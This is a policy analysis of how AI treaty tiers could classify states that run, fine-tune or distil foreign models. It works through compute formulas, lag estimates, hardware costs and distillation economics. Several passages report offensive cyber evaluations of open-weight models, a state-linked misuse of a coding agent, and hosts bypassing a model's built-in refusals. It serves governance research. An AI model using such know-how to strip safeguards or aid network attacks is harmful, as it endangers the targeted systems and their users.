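# How AI treaty tiers should treat states that acquire frontier capability through open weights or distillation

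## Treaty tiers and the ways to acquire a model without training one

In an AI treaty, states accept limits on how they and the companies on their territory develop and use artificial intelligence. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding treaty of this kind is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and sets no threshold for general-purpose models. Researchers have drafted stricter treaties that focus mainly on the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at a given date. Some of these drafts would require more of states with advanced AI than of states without it.

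Such a treaty needs a way to tell the states apart. The favoured measure is the amount of computation used to train a model, which works well as long as the state that has a powerful model also trained it, but this can no longer safely be assumed. A government can download a strong model, adapt it to its own purposes, or train its own model on a foreign model's answers. In each case, most of the heavy computation took place elsewhere.

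### Why duties might differ between states

One argument for unequal duties comes from the Kyoto Protocol's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds all states accountable for climate change while allowing for differences in their means (*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, 2025). Ullah and Sohail (2025) apply this principle to AI in *Regulating AI Across Borders*. General obligations would bind every party, and further commitments would rise with a state's capacity and technological level, much as the Paris Agreement lets each state set its own contribution and then submits it to regular review. They do not say how to measure a state's technological level.

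ICT4Peace (2026) argues instead from danger. It proposes a narrow set of binding rules against loss of control over frontier systems and against biological, cyber or military misuse. The rules would apply only to systems above a threshold of compute and capability. The proposal follows the example of bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left other banks to national law.

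Both arguments put heavy duties on the United States and China, but they lead to different results for a poor state that downloads a strong model. That state should have few duties if duties depend on means, but its poverty is irrelevant if they depend on danger. A treaty that borrows the language of climate law and the purpose of bank regulation will have to choose between means and danger as the basis for duties.

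Not every draft distinguishes between states in this way. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would apply the same thresholds to all parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also set the same training limits for everyone, but it would give the United States and China a special position on the council that governs the agreement. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. The United States has already sorted states into tiers in national law, through a short-lived export rule of January 2025.

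### Obligation tiers and the indicators behind them

An obligation tier is a class of states that share the same duties under a treaty. For example, states in a low tier might only have to report serious incidents, while those in a high tier might also have to admit inspectors to their data centres. Reclassification moves a state from one tier to another and so changes its duties. To decide when to reclassify a state, the treaty body needs an indicator, which is a quantity it can measure or the state must declare, and a threshold at which the state changes tier.

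Input indicators measure what goes into making AI, such as the computation used to train a model (training compute) or the number of chips a state holds. Capability indicators measure what a model can do, for example by its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses both, although its tiers classify AI systems, not states. Regulators can know training compute before training begins, but its relationship to capability changes as algorithms improve, so the proposal uses it only to set a floor. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but test questions leak into training data and the best models bunch together near the maximum score. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to replicate without human assistance, cost the most and are given the most weight at the boundary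 of the upper tiers. The proposal places a system in the highest tier that any one criterion indicates.

To apply this scheme to states, a treaty must also define which systems count as a state's own: those trained on its territory, those run there, or both. A system's training compute and test scores are the same wherever it runs, so they can't be assigned to a state without that definition. For most of the field's history, the choice of definition would have made little difference.

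### How developers make a model and how others use it

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the developer's chips process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gradually adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant through selected examples, feedback on its answers, and practice on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question.

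Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training. A standard approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each training token. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more. Only active weights count because many recent models send each token through only part of their weights. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 3.3×10^13, or about 2×10^25 FLOP. A table in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) shows that treaty drafts forbid training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

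The formula fits pre-training best. It misses, for instance, the compute used when a model generates its own practice answers during post-training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report disagreement over whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference. They still find that most treaty proposals use training compute as a first filter for models that may be dangerous, because it tends to rise with capability and because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

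Inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, is far smaller per use than training compute. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so only the first two of the six operations are needed. A 1,000-token answer from the model above takes about 2×10^14 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the compute used to train it.

*Article II*, the definitions section of a draft AI treaty, rates 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at a combined 15,840 trillion operations per second. Scher and colleagues put the price of such a set at about $500,000 in 2025. At full theoretical speed, which no real system sustains, those chips would take about 40 years to train the model and about a hundredth of a second to do the arithmetic for the answer. Owning enough hardware to run a model is therefore almost no evidence of being able to train it.

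Developers let others use their models in two main ways. They can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Or they can keep the weights and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send questions over the internet and receive answers from a model running on the developer's servers.

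API access lasts only as long as the developer and its government allow it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. A state that already had a model's weights on its own servers could keep using the model despite such an order.

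### Four states

Four hypothetical states show what this means for a tier rule. State A downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged. State B downloads one and fine-tunes it by training it further on a comparatively small set of the state's own data. State C uses distillation, collecting answers from a stronger foreign model through an API and training an open-weight base model on them. State D trains a model from scratch with 2×10^25 FLOP.

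| State | Route | Training compute spent at home | Source of the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Downloads and runs an open-weight model | None | The foreign developer |
| B | Fine-tunes an open-weight model | Small | Mostly the foreign developer, partly its own data |
| C | Distils a foreign API model into an open-weight base | Small beside D's | Two foreign developers: one made the base, the other the teacher |
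| D | Trains from scratch | 2×10^25 FLOP | Its own training run |

Suppose A's and D's models are about equally capable. A treaty that sorts states by domestic training compute puts D in a high tier and A in the lowest, because A used none. If the treaty sorts by model capability instead, both states are in the same tier. Existing law does little to address this discrepancy. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and none has built an independent technical check on whether someone has avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

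The supposition is plausible. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP. If State A runs gpt-oss-120B, it has 5×10^24 FLOP of inherited compute, meaning training compute that others used for a model it reuses. State D has used four times as much. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold compute advantage offsets sixteen months of algorithmic progress, so if D's engineers use methods sixteen months behind the foreign developer's, their extra compute only brings them level with A.

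### Making, running and running at scale

The disagreement over A and D arises because a tier rule can classify a state by three different things: the models it can make, the models it can run, and the scale at which it can run them. Woodward and Rogoyski draw part of this distinction when they separate sovereignty over training from sovereignty over inference. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a fine-tuned national model costs single-digit millions. They consider frontier training, which costs billions and compounds each year, out of reach for states that start with little or no capability. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the gaps between them are wide enough to remain even if the figures are considerably wrong.

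If a treaty aims to slow or stop the advance of the frontier, it matters what models a state can make. Scher and colleagues propose such a treaty because they fear that AI far beyond human ability would escape human control. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. State D clearly concerns them, while State A adds nothing to the frontier as long as it only runs models that others have published. Even for this purpose, compute is an imperfect guide. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a cap on training compute, through better data and algorithms.

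A state's ability to misuse AI depends on which models it can run, regardless of who trained them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over, the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It was weaker than the closed models but still dangerous, and any of States A to D could run a model like it.

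An attacker may not even need the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's commercial coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic could see activity on its own service and detected the campaign. When State A runs a copy on its own servers, no foreign developer is monitoring its use, which is a reason for a treaty to treat running a model as more than having access to one.

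How often a state can use a model's capabilities depends on how many chips it has, not on how it acquired the model. In tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026, one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. A state with a handful of chips can make a few such attempts at a time, while one with a large data centre can run thousands continuously. The same is true of harmless work and of the rapid automation that Scher and colleagues list among the threats to economic stability. A treaty body would struggle to count a state's chips from public records. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn that companies rarely disclose a full inventory of their clusters, and that knowing a commercial cloud region exists does not show how many AI chips it contains.

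The chips that run a model at scale can also train one, so Scher and colleagues begin their monitoring of chips by asking whether an owner is using them to run existing models or to train new ones. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs three to five billion dollars by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. If each processor were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 per cent of its peak, the cluster could complete State D's entire training run in about six days. If State A bought such a cluster to serve its downloaded model to its whole population, its domestic training compute would still be zero, but it would have the hardware for a run like State D's. It would still lack the training data and experienced engineers, which Woodward and Rogoyski think money alone does not buy.

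## Downloading and running an open-weight model

To put a foreign model into service, State A needs a copy of the weights, enough chips to hold them and some engineers to set up the software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes the same steps when it tests Chinese models, as its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and loaded them onto cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. Z.ai seems to serve its customers a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed, so CAISI used that version too. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its copy worked properly. CAISI did not train anything or send a question to Z.ai during this process.

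### How far open-weight models lag

How much State A gains from a download depends on the open-weight baseline, which is the capability of the best open-weight model at a given date. Evaluators usually express the gap between this baseline and the frontier as a lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model first scored as well as the open-weight model.

CAISI (2026) applied a method from school testing to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that it evaluated in April. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

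p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

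*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography. It also ran them on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. Overall, it estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

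Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and averages the lag of the best open-weight models over time. It finds a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026, up from the three months and 7 points it measured earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. AISI, by contrast, saw open-weight models catching up on cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber skills.

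Two other writers rely on Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the company's Intelligence Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the company's newer Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and extended the series to 3 December.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
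|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
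| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 175 days at release |

### Why the estimates differ

For GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the lag behind the frontier range from 3.4 months to almost seven, so the choice of model explains only part of the spread. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind.

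The measured gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends a good deal on whether developers could have seen the test questions. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, rather than eight. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on a public set of mathematics contest problems, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a software test that CAISI keeps private. *how far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of its Intelligence Index to private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report. Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to practical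 agent tasks, so hiding questions and answers may not account for the whole change.

Other errors overstate the lag. According to the LessWrong comparison, evaluators who use an open-weight model through an outside hosting company may get a degraded copy. CAISI avoided this by running its own copies. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

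Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

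Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that a general score can be a poor guide to a particular danger. On Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the joint British and American test that month, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The attack runs across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens.

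The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked them to build working attacks. The strongest American models were able to run arbitrary code using 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 using none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on Claude's answers could explain the gap. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way, the model would have learned little about building such attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. The test can't show whether Moonshot did so, and it was preliminary, with few benchmarks.

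Open-weight models did better in two more recent company tests. In November the security firm A Security had seven models look for flaws planted in web applications, which were built for the test so that no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best result, finding 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But each model started with a list of 100 leads, and the only closed models tested were from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the comparison excluded Claude Opus 5.5, which then led the Intelligence Index. In Vals's test on simulated corporate networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model 81 per cent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Open-weight models may thus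 be close to the frontier at finding common flaws in web applications but well behind it at attacking a hardened browser.

The comparison also depends on which closed models are chosen. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary foreign customers get these models with the safeguards on. On dangerous tasks, State A with its own copy of Kimi K3 is therefore closer in capability to such a customer than the scores suggest, and might even be ahead.

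Even a single index leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, a score of 152 with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval contains the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Suppose a treaty's upper tier covered states no more than six months behind the frontier. If State A ran GLM-5.2 on the day of its release, AISI's short tasks would put the state in that tier, the simulated attack would put it outside, and CAISI's general result would put it almost exactly at the threshold.

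### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3 suits a worked example because it is large and Moonshot has published its dimensions. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and a 4-bit format called MXFP4 for the weights. The chips must hold all the weights in memory, even though each token passes through only a small share of them. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights take:

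2.8×10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4×10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

The real figure is somewhat higher because MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, bringing the total to about 1.49 TB. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot also kept some parts of the model, including its attention layers, at higher precision. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes (GB) each hold 1.28 TB, so a cluster at the 16-H100 registration threshold of one treaty draft is fast enough to run the model but has too little memory to hold it. A single Dell server with eight B300 chips, which the model card lists as compatible, has more than 2 TB of memory.

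Each conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for the text so far. Based on the layer sizes that SemiAnalysis lists, a conversation at Kimi K3's full length of about a million tokens would need roughly 25 to 30 GB. One server could hold the model and a limited number of these long conversations. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a proper service. Spreading the model across more chips leaves more memory on each one for users' conversations.

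A cluster of 64 H100s would cost $2 million at Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 for 16. The same number of newer chips would cost $3.2 million at an assumed $50,000 each, including a share of the servers and network. Buildings, electricity and staff would add to both figures.

For the output, take two operations per active weight, or about 2.1×10^11 for each token. Sixty-four H100s have a combined peak of about 6.3×10^16 operations a second. They run far below that peak when they generate text, since they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If they reach 10 per cent of it, the cluster produces:

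0.1 × 6.3×10^16 ÷ 2.1×10^11 = 30,000 tokens a second, or about 2.6 billion a day

The 10 per cent figure is a guess. At 5 per cent the cluster would produce 1.3 billion tokens a day, at 10 per cent 2.6 billion, and at 20 per cent about 5 billion. If each civil servant used 20,000 tokens a day, 2.6 billion would be enough for 130,000 of them. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so buying that many from its API would cost about $39,000 a day. A cluster in use day and night would therefore recover its $2 million cost in less than two months, before running costs. But few government services are that busy, and a cluster that sat idle half the time might cost more than the API.

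### More copies and better models

A second cluster doubles the output without making the model any better at a single attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national service at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $2 million a cluster, that would buy roughly 10 to 100 clusters, which together would produce 26 to 260 billion tokens a day.

Where State A can tell whether an attempt has worked, numbers make up for some lack of skill. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt has the same chance and doesn't depend on the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

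1 − 0.9^n

The open-weight model's chance of succeeding at least once is 65 per cent in 10 attempts and 90 per cent in 22. The best closed model, which succeeded seven times in ten, would pass 90 per cent in two attempts. At 100 million tokens an attempt, one cluster could make 26 attempts a day.

The true number is probably much higher. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro at only $1.19, which makes sense only if nearly all of the tokens were text the model had already processed. DeepSeek charges less than a hundredth of its normal input price for such text, which takes little computation to read again.

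Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the simulation favors the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI point out that it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempts might expose the attacker. More attempts may also be useless if the task is beyond the model, as the Chrome flaws seem to have been for Kimi K3. Still, a rule based only on the best model in each state would treat a state with one cluster the same as a state with a hundred.

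State A's capability can also rise while its hardware stays the same. IT之家 reported that in late October no model with published weights scored above 32 on the new Intelligence Index. On 4 November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as Kimi K3 with further post-training and puts its size at about 3 trillion parameters. A state that had built a cluster for Kimi K3 could probably install the new model on the same chips, without changing its chip count or domestic training compute.

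### Renting the chips abroad

State A can rent a cluster instead of buying one. CAISI ran both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud chips. At an assumed $3 an hour for each H100, renting 64 H100s would cost about $4,600 a day, or $1.7 million a year. A year's rent is close to the purchase price, so renting saves money mainly when use is short or uneven. A state that wanted several thousand chips for one week could rent them if a provider had them available.

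Renting also separates the state that uses the model from the state where the chips are. Suppose the data centre is in State E. A treaty that counts chips by territory would add them to State E's total, and State A could serve its whole government with no chips to declare. To classify State A correctly, the treaty body would need the cloud company to report its foreign customers and how many chips each rents. The company already has that information for billing, so a rented cluster is easier to trace than one in a ministry's own building, provided State E is a party to the treaty and makes its companies report.

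Renting makes State A somewhat less independent, because the cloud company or State E's government can close its account. State A can keep a copy of the weights at home and move to another provider, but its service stops until it finds one with enough chips. It could also buy API access from a company that hosts open-weight models and leave all the engineering to others. It would then be like any other API customer, except that it could get the same model from a rival company if the first one cut it off.

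### Whether anyone can take the model back

State A would have no such alternative with a closed model. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the US order of June 2026, no other company could offer them. But anyone with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.2, which came out that month. By yaroslavvb's figures, it scored 51 in mid-June on the Intelligence Index of the time, against 60 for Fable 5, and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. A state that could run GLM-5.2 therefore fell back a few months when it lost Fable 5, while a state with no chips, owned or rented, had to find another API.

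The order would also have changed some states' tiers under any rule that counted models available through an API as part of a state's capability. States that relied on Fable 5 would have dropped in tier when Anthropic switched it off and risen again when it returned on 1 July, although nothing had changed on their own territory.

A developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them. If it keeps them private, it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and take the model offline. AISI points out that publishing permanently removes all of these options, because others can copy the files, share them and run them unmonitored. CAISI adds that whoever hosts an open-weight model can bypass its built-in refusals, however well they hold up against ordinary users. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, and a state that broke the terms might face a legal claim, but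 the state's copy would still work. This permanence is a large part of the dispute over whether governments should restrict open weights at all.

The releasing state and its companies do control what they publish next. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, or Beijing could forbid the release, perhaps under the export controls that China has drafted. State A would then be left with an ageing model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. Unless a successor is released, the lag grows by at least a day every day. State A could switch to an American open-weight model, but the best one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind on Raschka's measure.

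An old model can do everything it could do when it was new. If a treaty set its upper tier at a fixed test score, State A would stay in that tier for as long as it kept the files and the chips to run them. If the treaty instead defined the tier by distance from the frontier, State A would leave it after some months, once the frontier had moved far enough ahead. Whether that would be safe depends on what defenders do in the meantime. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before the same abilities spread without safeguards. Those repairs would make an old model less dangerous even though its score stays the same, but unrepaired networks would remain as vulnerable to it as before.

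## Fine-tuning and distillation: how they work, what they cost and how much they transfer

State A has to wait for someone else to publish a better model. States B and C can improve their models by training them further, B on its own data and C on a stronger model's answers. Both need better engineers than State A does, but little extra computation.

### Fine-tuning

Suppose State B's health ministry wants a model that answers patients in the national language and follows national guidelines. It collects questions together with answers that its doctors have written. The model reads a question and, at each position in the answer, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then computes a loss, which measures how unlikely the model found the doctors' answer:

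L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t of the answer, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. A token that the model gave a 50 per cent probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 5 per cent adds 3.0. The software changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next examples. Pre-training uses the same loss on trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning needs far less data because the model already has language skills and general knowledge, and the new examples mostly steer how it uses them.

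Training a model takes more memory than running it. For each weight, the software stores the weight itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections, which together take about 16 bytes in a common set-up. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 512 GB, which fits on 16 H100s. Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB, the combined memory of 560 H100s.

Engineers can avoid most of this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, the adapted matrix is:

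W′ = W + UV

U is 8,000 by 16 and V is 16 by 8,000, so together they have 256,000 weights, or 0.4 per cent of the 64 million in W. A state that runs Kimi K3 on a 64-chip cluster could therefore probably fine-tune it on the same chips.

### The two forms of distillation

Distillation puts a stronger model in the place of the doctors. The term covers two techniques, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains. Google researchers developed the original one in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In this form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible output. Applied to a language model, the loss at one position in the text is:

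L = −Σ q_v log p_v

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, q_v is the teacher's probability for token v, and p_v is the student's. Engineers often soften both sets of probabilities first, using a temperature τ. If z_v is the raw score a model gives to token v, the softened probability is e^(z_v/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A temperature above 1 raises the small probabilities, so the student learns more from the teacher's second and third choices.

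Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90 per cent, Sydney at 8 and Melbourne at 2, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. Without softening, the student's loss is 0.60. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In the second form, the teacher writes an answer and the student trains on the text. The loss is the same as State B's, but uses the teacher's tokens instead of the doctors'. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student's loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and that one answer gives the student no information about the probability the teacher assigned to Sydney. Over many answers, the teacher would write Canberra 90 per cent of the time and Sydney 8 per cent, and the average loss would again be 0.60. The student can therefore get the same information from written answers as from the probabilities,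 but it needs many more examples.

Today distillation usually means this second form. Toner describes it as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. She notes that big developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does with Gemini Flash. These developers hold the teacher's weights, so they can use either form. Training on written answers uses the same computation as ordinary fine-tuning, so the only difference between States B and C is who wrote the examples.

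### What a closed API provides

To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, State C needs the teacher's probability for every possible token at each position, and the student must divide text into the same tokens as the teacher. A closed API normally returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Matching probabilities is therefore practical mainly when State C has the teacher's weights.

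Text is still very useful for distillation. Customers can have the model answer questions, grade a student model's answers, or write new problems for the student to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports all three uses. Developers often withhold a model's full reasoning and return only a summary, because the reasoning is especially useful for training. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation says in C4ISRNET's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) that it is much harder to teach a model the reasoning behind an answer than the answer itself.

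Developers' contracts prohibit some distillation that is technically possible. OpenAI restricts using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access in China. Academics distil commercial models too, and Toner says that most people in the field accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with the teacher model. A ministry that distilled a model for its own staff would fall somewhere between academic use and building a competitor.

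In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, images |
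| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched almost half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore keep up with the newest model on sale, whereas State A has to wait for new weights to be released.

The numbers have since grown. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), an Argentine news report on Anthropic's September findings, gives more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba, 23 million for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek and 3.4 million for Z.ai, nearly all between May and July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* reports that an earlier letter from Anthropic to two US senators put Alibaba at 28.8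 million exchanges from April to June. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together, and their difference suggests how uncertain such tallies are. All the counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest and supports export controls on chips.

### The compute for States B and C

Suppose State B fine-tunes a model with 50 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens, roughly the text of 10,000 books. By the standard approximation, this takes:

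6 × 5×10^10 × 10^9 = 3×10^20 FLOP

Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters and would take about 6×10^20 operations. LoRA would save up to a third of the compute because it skips computing corrections to the frozen weights.

State C trains an open-weight base with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, on 16 million exchanges, as many as Anthropic counted in February. Anthropic does not give their length, so assume 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion in total:

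6 × 3.2×10^10 × 3.2×10^10 = 6×10^21 FLOP

The times below assume 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. They are based on arithmetic alone, not memory limits, so State B would need more chips or LoRA if its model had many inactive parameters to hold in memory.

| Run | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | State D's FLOP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 1 billion | 3×10^20 | 13 hours | 67,000 |
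| State C | 32 billion | 6×10^21 | 11 days | 3,300 |
| State C, with 20,000 tokens per exchange | 320 billion | 6×10^22 | 112 days | 330 |
| State D | 33 trillion | 2×10^25 | 100 years | 1 |

The third row uses longer exchanges because their length is the weakest assumption. A coding session can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Even at that length, State C uses a small fraction of State D's compute.

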